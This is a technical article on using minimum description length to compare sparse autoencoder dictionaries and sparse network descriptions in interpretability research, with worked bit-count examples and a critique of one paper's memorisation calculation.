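# Description length as a criterion for sparse activations and sparse connections in neural networks

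## Units, connections and description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to send a description to a receiver under a stated code. Statisticians use it to choose between models of a data set. Under the minimum description length (MDL) rule, they choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, have borrowed this rule to choose between accounts of a network. To apply it, they must decide what to describe and how many bits each part of the description takes.

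### What a network consists of

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which may stand for an image or a piece of text, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A common choice, the ReLU, is a function that replaces negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations vary with the input.

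A neural network can be drawn as a computational graph, with units as nodes and an edge wherever one unit directly affects another. In a standard fully connected layer, every unit feeds every unit of the next, so two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units have a million edges between them. A sparse graph lacks most of the possible edges. Sparse connections don't imply sparse activations, or vice versa. A network with few edges can still have most of its units active on every input, and one with a million edges can have only a handful of active units.

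### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Describing a network neuron by neuron would work well if each neuron stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real vision models behave like this, but they seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example of a more typical language-model neuron, which responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

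Part of the explanation is that a network representing more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) spells out this application of the pigeonhole principle. Explaining how a network can do this requires some geometry. The activations of d neurons form a point in d-dimensional space. Most of this literature defines a feature as a direction in that space, ideally one that stands for a single concept. When several features are present, their directions add up, each scaled by how strongly the feature is active. A neuron is the special case of a direction that lies along one axis.

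A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with d. Features assigned to these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another. When one feature is active, others whose directions are slightly aligned with its own appear slightly active too. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere, and the non-linear functions can filter out small amounts of noise, so a network with sparse features may gain more from the extra directions than it loses to interference. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition.

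Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks that had to pass five features of varying importance through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues concede that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". But the superposition hypothesis has shaped how people look for features, because it implies that there are far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* states. A description in terms of features would then need a very long list of possible features,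 but very few of them for each input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network trained to describe another network's activations with a small number of active features. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all zero, and its decoder adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the original list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and usually penalises the total size of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and the number active on one input is called L0. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) give the example of an SAE for one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The SAE replaces the layer's 768 activations with about 65 active features from a dictionary of 25,000, and the rebuilt activations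 account for 93% of the variance in the originals. They add that nothing guarantees these features are the "true" factors behind the network's behaviour.

To tell whether 65 items out of 25,000 make a shorter description than 768 plain numbers, we need to measure both in the same unit.

### Counting in bits

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* measures information by the number of messages the sender could choose from, regardless of their meaning. Choosing among M equally likely messages takes log₂ M bits, so a choice between two takes one bit, and a teletype with 32 equally likely symbols sends five bits per symbol. Similarly, naming one item in a dictionary of D items takes log₂ D bits, or about 14.6 bits for 25,000 items.

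Messages are rarely all equally likely, so a good code gives shorter codewords to the more likely ones. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English. The ideal code length for an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and 6.6 bits for an event with probability 1/100. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* presents this correspondence between codes and probabilities as its central observation. Every probability distribution gives a code with these lengths (up to rounding), and every code that a receiver can decode symbol by symbol gives a distribution. Since probabilities cannot add up to more than one, no code can give every message a short codeword. A code can shorten at most one in 2ᵏ of the strings of a given length by more than k bits, so the chance of compressing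 a random string by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to report an event, the sum of p·log₂(1/p) over all events. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, reporting that it is active takes 6.6 bits and reporting that it is inactive takes about 0.0145 bits, for an average of 0.08 bits per input. A feature active on half of all inputs takes one bit per input. (Fractions of a bit make sense because a sender can encode many events together.) This is the basic reason why sparse activity takes few bits to describe.

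The sender also has to round activations and weights, because they are real numbers and an exact real number can have infinitely many digits. Precision is the number of bits used for each number. Eight bits distinguish 256 levels, and each extra bit doubles the count. The precision needed depends on how much error the receiver can accept.

### Two-part codes

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from the fact that the number of digits it takes to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes to have produced them. He proposed to choose the model, including its number of parameters and their values, that makes the description shortest. The earliest and simplest version of MDL, as Grünwald sets it out, is a two-part code. For data D, choose the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

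L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number it takes to describe the data with the hypothesis in hand. The sender transmits the rule first, and then whatever the rule leaves open.

Grünwald uses the example of a 10,000-bit string that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. Sending it directly takes 10,000 bits. It takes only about 33 if the sender and receiver have agreed on messages of the form "repeat this block so many times" and on a simple code from the same tutorial, which uses 2·log₂ k + 1 bits for a whole number k. The length of the block, four, takes 5 bits, the block itself takes 4, and the number of repeats takes about 24. The second part of the message is empty because these bits already specify the whole string.

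If ten of the 10,000 bits are flipped at random positions, the rule is still worth sending, but the receiver also needs corrections. It takes about 8 bits to encode the number of corrections and 13.3 bits to specify each position among the 10,000. The total rises to roughly 175 bits, most of them in the second part. Putting the ten exceptions into the rule instead would take about as many bits. This is why the sum L(H) + L(D | H) protects against overfitting. A curve with enough coefficients will pass through every point on a graph, including the noise, but the message must also include the coefficients.

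The second term is better defined than the first. Grünwald argues that once a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, log₂(1/P(D | H)) is the only reasonable code length for the second term. The first term has no such natural value, because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. If the receiver knows that the string has 10,000 bits and repeats a four-bit block, the sender needs to send only the block's 4 bits instead of 33. Sender and receiver must also agree on the code before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the sender could assign the codeword "1" to this particular string and describe it in a single bit.

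An old proposal to remove the arbitrariness is to let H be any computer program and measure the length of the shortest one that prints the data. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which matters little for long data but may decide the outcome for small samples. No program can find the shortest program for every data set, so practical MDL uses narrower codes whose lengths can be computed. Rissanen later developed one-part codes that remove the arbitrariness for many statistical models, but work on neural networks has mostly started from two-part codes.

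### Descriptions with a tolerance

If the receiver of the altered string can tolerate ten wrong bits in 10,000, the sender can omit the corrections, and the message goes back to 33 bits. Shannon had already treated this case, because nobody can send a continuous signal exactly. He defined the rate of a source as the lowest rate among all systems that achieve the fidelity the receiver requires. Shannon (1959) wrote this as a function R(d), the rate at a tolerated distortion d, and the subject is now called rate-distortion theory. For white noise with a limit on the mean square error, each halving of the permitted error adds the same number of bits per second, so the rate grows without limit as the permitted error approaches zero.

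This version suits neural networks better than the plain sum does. A statistician has noisy data and no access to whatever produced them, so has to trade complexity off against misfit, but someone interpreting a network can compute what it does on any input. For this reason, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the least complex account that meets it.

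Ayonrinde and colleagues do the same for SAEs, choosing the one with the shortest description among those whose loss stays below a tolerance ε. The loss can be either the error in the reconstructed activations or the amount by which the original network's predictions worsen when the reconstructed activations replace its own. An error in a direction that later layers ignore increases the first measure but not the second. Neither measure is enough to establish that an explanation follows the same steps as the network, so Gauderis and colleagues ask that an explanation let the receiver reconstruct each component it covers, as well as the final output.

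### What a code for a network may charge for

A message describing a network can contain four kinds of information. The first is which units are active on an input and their values. The number of bits this takes grows with the number of active units, the precision of each value and the logarithm of the dictionary size. The second is the dictionary, which gives each feature's direction and which a receiver needs to reconstruct the activations from those units and values. The third is the list of connections, for instance the two ends of every edge. The fourth is the weights, either all of them or only the parts the network uses on a given input.

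Shortening one of the four parts of the description often lengthens another. Gauderis and colleagues separate the description length of a network's wiring from that of its components, and note that breaking components into simpler pieces shortens the description of each piece but lengthens that of the diagram connecting them. Codes that leave out one of the four parts will not capture these tradeoffs.

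An item's contribution to the total description length depends on how often the sender must transmit it. In the scheme of Ayonrinde and colleagues, the sender transmits the feature activations for every input but the decoder, which holds the dictionary, only once. A dictionary of 25,000 directions with 768 numbers each, at an assumed eight bits per number, takes about 154 million bits. This adds 154 bits per input over a million inputs and a negligible 0.15 bits per input over a billion. Likewise, connections and weights that stay fixed for all inputs add very little per input on a large data set, but if the graph changes with the input, the sender must transmit it every time.

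The answer also depends on what the receiver already has. A receiver who has the original network and the input can compute every activation and needs no message. One who has the dictionary must be sent only the active features, and one who starts with nothing must be sent everything. Gauderis and colleagues point out that when the receiver is a person, the complexity of an explanation varies with that person's goals, prior knowledge and capacity to compute. There is no agreed way to measure these in bits.

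## The bits needed to describe active units

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a two-part code for a network's activations, in which the decoder is the hypothesis and the feature activations are the data encoded using it. In their comparisons, they count only the feature activations, because the sender transmits the decoder only once.

### A bound on the bits per input

Suppose that L0 features out of a dictionary of D are active on an input. For each one, the sender must specify which feature it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how active it is, which takes B bits at the chosen precision. Inactive features take no bits, because the receiver can set every feature that the message leaves out to zero. The description length DL is then at most about

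L0 · (B + log₂ D).

(This ignores the few bits that tell the receiver how many features to expect.)

The SAE for GPT-2 has L0 = 65 and D = 25,000. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume B = 7, an eight-bit number without its sign bit, because feature activations in this SAE are never negative. Each active feature takes 7 + 14.6 = 21.6 bits, so 65 of them take about 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

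The bound of 1,405 bits is loose because it includes bits for the order in which the features are listed, which the receiver doesn't need. The bound uses 950 bits to name the 65 features out of 25,000. Identifying them without an order takes about 647 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. This brings the total down to about 1,100 bits. A code that gives shorter codewords to more common features and values would reduce it further.

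But the SAE is lossy and accounts for only 93% of the variance, while the 5,376 bits encode every activation to seven-bit precision. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. Based on Shannon's rate-distortion theory, it may be very unfair. Sending a Gaussian signal with an error of 7% of its variance takes ½ · log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.92 bits per number, and no other signal with the same variance needs more. So some code can send all 768 activations with the same error as the SAE in at most 1,473 bits. GPT-2's activations probably need fewer, because they aren't Gaussian noise spread evenly over all directions. Most of the fourfold saving may therefore come from allowing this error, and the calculation doesn't settle whether the SAE's code is shorter than other codes with the same error.

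Other work that describes SAEs in terms of rate and distortion doesn't always measure the rate in bits. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 itself, which ignores the size of the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations. The L1 norm can represent a number of bits, but only under an assumption about how the activations are distributed. *Universal Regularizers For Robust Sparse Coding and Modeling* (2010) explains that a penalty ψ(a) on an activation a corresponds to the code length for a distribution proportional to e^(−ψ(a)). The L1 norm therefore fits activations whose probability falls exponentially with their size, and for any others the corresponding code uses more bits than necessary.

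### Independent additivity

Codes that approach Shannon's limit encode many numbers together, and nobody could tell what one part of such a message means. Ayonrinde and colleagues want descriptions that people can understand, so they add a requirement called independent additivity. An explanation e of the feature activations z₁, z₂, … has this property if

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Someone who understands each feature separately also understands any combination of them. How explanations add together depends on their kind. Vectors add number by number, and descriptions in words can be strung together like adjectives in a phrase.

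They require independent additivity because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs and far more combinations of three or more. If the meaning of a feature depended on which others were active, nobody could learn the dictionary. Independent additivity also lets a researcher change one feature and study the effect without keeping track of the rest.

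When explanations are vectors, a decoder that simply adds up directions satisfies the condition of independent additivity. This condition is easy to meet. Ayonrinde and colleagues count even the raw activations of GPT-2 as independently additive, though they consider them too entangled to interpret. The condition is more demanding for explanations in words, where it is an empirical question whether a label such as "French text" means the same thing whatever else is active. It also rules out non-linear decoders, which might compress the activations further, because they can make the effect of one feature depend on all the others.

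Ayonrinde and colleagues infer from this property that the length of the whole message should be the sum of the lengths for the individual features. With a good code, the average length for each feature is the entropy of its activations, so they add up these entropies to get the total. This step also assumes that the sender encodes each feature separately. Independent additivity doesn't require that, because it only restricts how the features combine into an explanation. A receiver could decode a message that covers all the features jointly, recover each activation, and then interpret them one at a time. The results of Ayonrinde and colleagues' two best-known examples depend on the choice of code.

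### When splitting a feature saves bits

SAEs with larger dictionaries tend to replace a feature with several narrower ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues examine when this feature splitting is worthwhile, using a small example with two features, A and B, that are each either on or off. An SAE can give each feature a direction and reconstruct an input that has both as the sum of the two directions. It can also produce identical reconstructions with three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, of which at most one is active at a time.

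If features A and B are independent and each is active on 10% of inputs, they occur together on 1% of inputs. Describing the two features takes 2·H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per input, where H(p) is the entropy of a feature that is active with probability p. Splitting them into three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, gives features that are active on 9%, 9% and 1% of inputs. These take 2·H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits, so splitting makes the description slightly longer.

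Now suppose A and B occur together on 8% of inputs. The two-feature description still takes 0.938 bits, because each feature is still active on 10% of inputs, but the three split features take only 2·H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits. The two dictionaries take the same number of bits when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of about 0.16.

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, from 0.2 to 0.19 if A and B are independent and from 0.2 to 0.12 if they usually occur together. The reduction always equals the probability that both are active, so anyone who chose an SAE by its L0 would split every pair of features that ever coincide and end up with one dictionary entry per input. Ayonrinde and colleagues see it as an advantage of description length that it limits splitting.

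Counting active features causes a different problem when the dictionary is too small to give every concept its own feature. In the toy model of Mencattini and colleagues, each activation is a sum of perpendicular concept directions, each on or off. If there are three concepts, i, j and k, and an SAE has two features that may both be active at once, it can use one feature for j and one for k, or merge i and j into one feature and keep the other for k. Merging gives the smaller error whenever i and j occur together more often than j occurs without i, since one active feature then represents both concepts. This can happen even if the concepts are uncorrelated. If i is active on 60% of inputs, independently of j, then 60% of the occurrences of j come with i, so merging gives the smaller error.

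Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, and found that pushing the features towards single concepts made the reconstruction worse at a given L0. Their theory assumes perpendicular concepts and features that are plain sums of concepts, and they don't claim that its formulas hold for real SAEs. The theory does show that an SAE can be optimal in both L0 and reconstruction error because its features mix concepts.

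### Coding features together

In the example with A and B, the two-feature description takes 0.938 bits however closely A and B are related, because its code does not use the relation. A joint code uses it by assigning one codeword to each of the four possibilities: neither, A alone, B alone and both. The joint code's average length is 0.938 bits if A and B are independent and 0.680 bits if they occur together on 8% of inputs.

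These lengths are the same for both dictionaries. Each of the four possibilities corresponds to exactly one set of active features in each dictionary, so a joint code can use the same four codewords for both. The preference for one dictionary over the other therefore comes entirely from coding the features separately.

The sum of the separate entropies equals the joint entropy plus a penalty for statistical dependence between the features. When A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the penalty is 0.258 bits for the two original features but only 0.005 bits for the three split features. When A and B are independent, the original features have no penalty, and the split features have a penalty of 0.016 bits because at most one of them can be active at a time. The joint entropy is the same for every dictionary that distinguishes the same four cases, so the dictionary with the shortest description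 under separate coding is the one whose features depend least on one another.

This criterion has some merit. A person who looks at features one at a time can't exploit their relations either, and learns more from each feature if it doesn't largely repeat another. But concepts that matter to a network may well be correlated. If the network computes with A and B, which happen to occur together most of the time, separate coding favours a dictionary that has a feature for "A without B" but none for A or for B.

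Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the case in which one feature implies another, as "bird" implies "animal". A conventional SAE could have one feature for birds and one for all other animals, which are never active together. If animals appear on 10% of inputs and half of them are birds, these two features take 2·H(0.05) = 0.573 bits under separate coding. A hierarchy would instead have one feature for all animals and one for birds, and the sender would encode the bird feature only when the animal feature is active. This takes H(0.1) + 0.1·H(0.5) = 0.569 bits. L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15 because a bird now activates two features, but the description is shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchy never takes more bits, and suggest building SAEs that match the hierarchical structure of the data.

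This comparison changes the code as well as the dictionary. Sending "bird" only when "animal" is active codes the two features jointly, and 0.569 bits is the joint entropy of the three possibilities. The conventional dictionary reaches the same length if its sender may also skip redundant messages, mentioning other animals only when there is no bird. If the sender must code "animal" and "bird" separately, as in the example with A and B, the hierarchy needs H(0.1) + H(0.05) = 0.755 bits, far more than the conventional dictionary needs.

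| Case | Features | L0 | Bits, coded separately | Bits, coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | A; B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| A and B independent | A alone; B alone; both | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| A and B together on 8% of inputs | A; B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
| A and B together on 8% of inputs | A alone; B alone; both | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| Animals on 10% of inputs, half of them birds | bird; other animal | 0.10 | 0.573 | 0.569 |
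| Animals on 10% of inputs, half of them birds | animal; bird | 0.15 | 0.755 | 0.569 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the conditional code because they think people naturally understand a small tree of features as a unit, so additivity needs to hold only between trees. They may be right, but this judgement about readers determines which relations the code may use, and therefore which dictionary has the shorter description.

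*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups the directions of a dictionary into blocks of b, so that the sender can name a whole block at once. Naming k active blocks out of G takes log₂(G choose k) bits. For instance, 32,768 directions form 8,192 blocks of four, and choosing 8 of those blocks takes about 89 bits, whereas choosing 32 directions individually takes about 362. The full description length also includes the bits for the coordinates within each active block, the bits for correcting the remaining error down to a fixed tolerance, and a share of the bits for the dictionary itself. The correction term allows dictionaries with different reconstruction errors to be compared, because it counts the bits each one needs to reach the same tolerance.

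Fel and colleagues applied this measure to DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. With a permitted error of 20% of the variance, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every dictionary size and number of active blocks they tried. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Larger blocks leave less error to correct but require more coordinates. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks used only about three on average.

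This suggests that directions in DINOv3 become active in groups often enough for a shared label to save bits. However, the formula counts bits for the ordinary SAE as if every combination of active features were equally likely. If some of its features regularly appear together, a joint code could describe them in fewer bits without changing the dictionary, and the advantage of blocks would shrink.

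### Several descriptions of the same activations

Even with a fixed dictionary, the same activations can have more than one description. A dictionary of 25,000 directions in a 768-dimensional space has far more directions than are needed to span the space, so different sets of features can add up to the same vector. Suppose the dictionary contains f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − 3f₁. (SAE directions usually have length one, so f₃ would need rescaling, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Then f₁ + f₂ is the same vector as 4f₁ + f₃. Both descriptions have two active features and the same reconstruction error, but if f₂ and f₃ have different labels, the descriptions give different explanations. The SAE's encoder outputs one of them, but another encoder trained for the same dictionary might output the other.

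L0 is a whole number on any one input, so ties like this are easy to produce. Description length can usually break them. Suppose that when f₁ is active, its value is close to 1 a quarter of the time and close to 4 one time in 64. A value near 1 then takes two bits to describe, and a value near 4 takes six. If f₂ and f₃ take the same number of bits, the description f₁ + f₂ is four bits shorter.

This way of choosing is somewhat circular, because the probabilities come from activations an encoder has already produced. An encoder that always chose 4f₁ + f₃ would make values close to 4 common and f₃ more common than f₂, which could reverse the preference. One would have to choose the code and the encoder together, and there may be several stable combinations. A shorter description also doesn't make it more likely that later layers of the network respond to f₂ rather than f₃.

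### How much error to allow

A tolerance allows still more descriptions, since any set of features that reconstructs the input closely enough will do. To compare SAEs at a tolerance ε, Ayonrinde and colleagues train several that meet it, then round their feature activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows. The resulting precision was about five bits per active feature in their experiment on handwritten digits. The description length is the sum of the entropies of the rounded activations.

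The tolerance ε therefore affects both the number of features and the bits used for each. For the GPT-2 SAE, one more bit of precision adds 65 bits per token. One SAE may give the shortest description at a loose tolerance and another at a strict one, so a comparison of their description lengths is incomplete without ε.

Fel and colleagues choose the tolerance based on what the activations are used for. They rounded DINOv3's activations in steps and passed them to linear models for three tasks. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the rounded activations explained only about 80% of the variance in the originals. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. Choosing the tolerance this way is less arbitrary than picking a number. However, rounding spreads errors over all directions, while an SAE may concentrate the same amount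 of error in the few directions that a task depends on.

Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction error and L0 together don't determine which information an SAE preserves. The proof uses two inputs with activations (a, 0) and (0, a). One SAE reconstructs the first input as (a + δ, 0) and the second perfectly, and another SAE does the reverse. Both have one active feature per input and a squared error of δ². But one SAE can distort a linear readout, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the activations, while the other leaves it unchanged. A code that treats the two features alike gives both descriptions the same length, so counting bits doesn't distinguish the two SAEs either.

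To preserve more readouts, Deshpande trained SAEs with an additional penalty for differences between the predictions of linear readouts fitted to the original activations and those of readouts fitted to the reconstruction. He tested this on one layer of GPT-2 with dictionaries of 16,384 features, about 31 of them active per token. In three pairs of training runs, the penalty reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6–11.4% without increasing the reconstruction error. Of the random readouts he tried, 67–69% clearly improved and 9–10% clearly got worse.

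Other measures of fidelity gave mixed results. When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original than with the standard SAEs. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a test where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In one pair of SAEs for another language model, Pythia, the penalty didn't make it easier to detect known concepts from a handful of features. A tolerance therefore has to specify both which uses of the activations matter and how much error is acceptable. Deshpande held dictionary size and the target L0 fixed and didn't measure description length, so the results don't show how many bits it would take to preserve more of these uses at once.

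## Dictionary size against complexity per input

An SAE with a larger dictionary can usually reach the same reconstruction error with fewer active features, because it has more directions available. But each active feature then takes more bits to specify, and the dictionary takes more bits to send. L0 counts only the active features, so it favours larger dictionaries. Description length also includes these extra bits, so in principle we can use it to choose the dictionary size.

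### How far L0 must fall

Under the bound L0 · (B + log₂ D), doubling the dictionary adds one bit to every index, so each active feature takes B + log₂ D + 1 bits. The description gets shorter only if L0 falls by more than a fraction 1/(B + log₂ D + 1).

For the GPT-2 SAE, with D = 25,000, L0 = 65 and B = 7, doubling the dictionary to 50,000 entries raises the bits per active feature from 21.6 to 22.6. Dividing the original 1,405 bits by 22.6 gives 62.1, so the larger dictionary shortens the description if it reaches the same error with fewer than about 62 active features, 4.4% below the original 65. With a code that doesn't send the order of the features, the threshold is about 61.

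Whether L0 falls this far depends on what the new entries represent. If each of the 25,000 features splits into two narrower ones, exactly one of which is active whenever the original was, L0 stays at 65 and the message grows by 65 bits per token. If the new entries instead stand for pairs of old features that often occur together, each use of a new entry lowers L0 by one. Three such uses per token bring L0 down to 62, which is just enough.

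A sender could also keep L0 at 65 and use the larger dictionary to reduce the error. In the code of Fel and colleagues, the saving then comes from a shorter correction of the remaining error. Doubling D still adds about 65 bits of indices. To save as many bits on the correction, the unexplained variance has to fall by about 11%, for instance from 7% to 6.2% of the total. (This assumes an error that is equally large in all 768 dimensions and stays above the tolerance in each.)

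### Why longer indices may not stop the growth

The doubling rule gets easier to satisfy as the dictionary grows, because one extra bit matters less when each feature already takes many. Suppose that L0 falls as a power of the dictionary size, in proportion to D^(−α). The bound is then proportional to

D^(−α) · (B + log₂ D),

which falls with D whenever α is greater than 1.44/(B + log₂ D). (The 1.44 is 1/ln 2.) At 25,000 entries, this threshold is 0.067. At a million it is 0.054, and it keeps shrinking. So once a doubling saves bits, every later doubling saves bits too, for as long as the power law holds. The only turning point on this curve is a maximum.

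With α = 0.1, for example, each doubling of the dictionary lowers L0 by 6.7%. The first reduces L0 from 65 to 60.6 and the description length from 1,405 to 1,371 bits. After ten doublings, the dictionary has 25.6 million entries, L0 is 32.5 and the description length is 1,027 bits. The longer indices produce a minimum in description length only if the decline in L0 slows down.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) analyses a similar trade-off in tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens for the same text, but each token takes more bits (log₂ V for a vocabulary of size V, if all codewords have equal length). The paper concludes that the total number of bits can have a minimum but need not, and that the position of any minimum depends on how quickly the token strings shorten as the vocabulary grows. For the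 answer labels of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the minimum is at a vocabulary of 413, where the last of the four labels becomes a single token and can't get any shorter. The full text of the answers keeps getting shorter beyond that size, and its minimum is at 38,968. The answers in another exam, GPQA, are almost as long as MMLU's but shorten slowly, so their minimum is at only 435.

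L0 corresponds to the number of tokens in this comparison. If L0 soon stops falling as the dictionary grows, an SAE's description length will reach its minimum at a modest dictionary size. If L0 keeps falling, there may be no minimum at any practical size. Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 blocks for DINOv3, and reconstruction error fell with dictionary size across the whole range. They held the number of active blocks fixed instead of the error, so this doesn't directly measure how L0 falls, but it gives no sign that larger dictionaries had stopped helping.

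### One entry per token

The extreme case is a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation vector in the data set. Each token then has one active feature and, apart from rounding, no reconstruction error. For a billion tokens, the index takes log₂ 10⁹ = 29.9 bits and the value takes 7, for a total of about 37 bits per token. If we count only the feature activations, this description is 38 times shorter than the SAE's 1,405 bits, even though the dictionary captures no regularity in the activations.

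Counting the dictionary's length changes the result. Each entry consists of 768 numbers, which take 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits at eight bits per number. Over a billion tokens, the SAE's dictionary adds only 0.15 bits per token. In the memorising dictionary, each entry serves a single token, so the total is 6,144 + 37 = 6,181 bits per token. Sending the activations directly at the same precision takes 6,144 bits per token, because the memorising dictionary is the raw data and the other 37 bits only identify which entry belongs to each token.

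Ayonrinde and colleagues' reason for leaving out the dictionary holds for any dictionary of fixed size. But a dictionary with one entry per token grows as fast as the data set, and it then makes up more than 99% of the full message. A comparison that lets the dictionary grow without counting its length therefore doesn't rule out memorising the data.

The table combines these description lengths for a billion GPT-2 tokens. Every row except the last uses the power law for L0 with α = 0.1, an illustrative value, not a measured one.

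| Dictionary entries | L0 | Index and value, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 | 0.15 | 1,405 |
| 400,000 | 49.3 | 1,262 | 2.5 | 1,264 |
| 6.4 million | 37.3 | 1,105 | 39 | 1,145 |
| 102.4 million | 28.3 | 951 | 629 | 1,580 |
| 1 billion (one per token) | 1 | 37 | 6,144 | 6,181 |

Under these assumptions, the shortest description uses a dictionary of about nine million entries and takes 1,141 bits per token. With only a million tokens of data, each entry adds a thousand times as many bits per token, and the best dictionary has only about 6,000 entries. More data justifies a larger dictionary because rare patterns then occur often enough for an entry to shorten the description. The best size therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the network, so if L0 followed a power law, the minimum would not give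 "the number of features in GPT-2".

A single new entry shortens the whole message if it saves more than 6,144 bits over the data set, not counting its effect on the other indices. An entry that saves ten bits each time it is active must be active on at least 615 tokens, or about one token in 1.6 million. An entry that replaces all 65 active features at once saves around 1,368 bits per use, so it needs only five uses. Description length therefore allows a dictionary to memorise a whole activation vector if nearly the same vector recurs that often. Many vectors will never recur closely enough, because the activations at a token in a language model usually depend on all the text before it.

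An SAE from *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows that these proportions are realistic for a larger language model. It has 65,536 entries of 4,096 numbers each, with about 128 active per token, and was trained on one billion tokens. With seven bits per value, the indices and values of the active entries take at most 128 × (7 + 16) = 2,944 bits per token. The dictionary adds 2.1 bits per token at eight bits per number, or 8.6 at the 32 bits used in training. A dictionary with one entry per token would add 32,768 bits per token, even at eight bits per number.

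The argument doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of eight bits. Fel and colleagues count ½ · log₂ N bits for each free number in the dictionary, where N is the number of tokens. This is a standard choice in MDL because the error in a parameter estimated from N observations typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so further digits would mostly be noise. For a billion tokens, this is about 15 bits per number. The GPT-2 dictionary then adds 0.29 bits per token, which is still negligible, while a dictionary with one entry per token would add about 11,500.

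### The figure of 13,993 bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also conclude, without counting the dictionary, that the memorising extreme has a longer description than the SAE. They calculate its description length as 13,993 bits per token. Their dictionary has one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. This gives D = 50,257¹²⁸, whose base-2 logarithm is 1,999. With L0 = 1 and B = 7, however, their own bound is 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits.

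A reader of an online version of the paper calculated 1,998.98 bits and asked where 13,993 came from. One of the paper's authors replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, the number of bits in each value. But the sender transmits the value only once, so the bound adds those seven bits to the index, giving 2,006. The author also noted that 1,999 bits would still exceed the SAE's 1,405. The corrected total does too, so the SAE still has the shorter description.

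The choice of D changes the comparison. The paper introduces this dictionary as having a row for each activation in the data set, but 50,257¹²⁸ counts every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and almost none of these occur in the data. A data set of a billion tokens has at most a billion different activation vectors, so identifying one takes 30 bits, not 1,999. Without a dictionary term, the memorising extreme then has a much shorter description than the SAE. Ayonrinde and colleagues are right that description length can rule out such solutions, but it does so through the length of the dictionary, which their comparison omits.

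### Looking for a minimum in experiments

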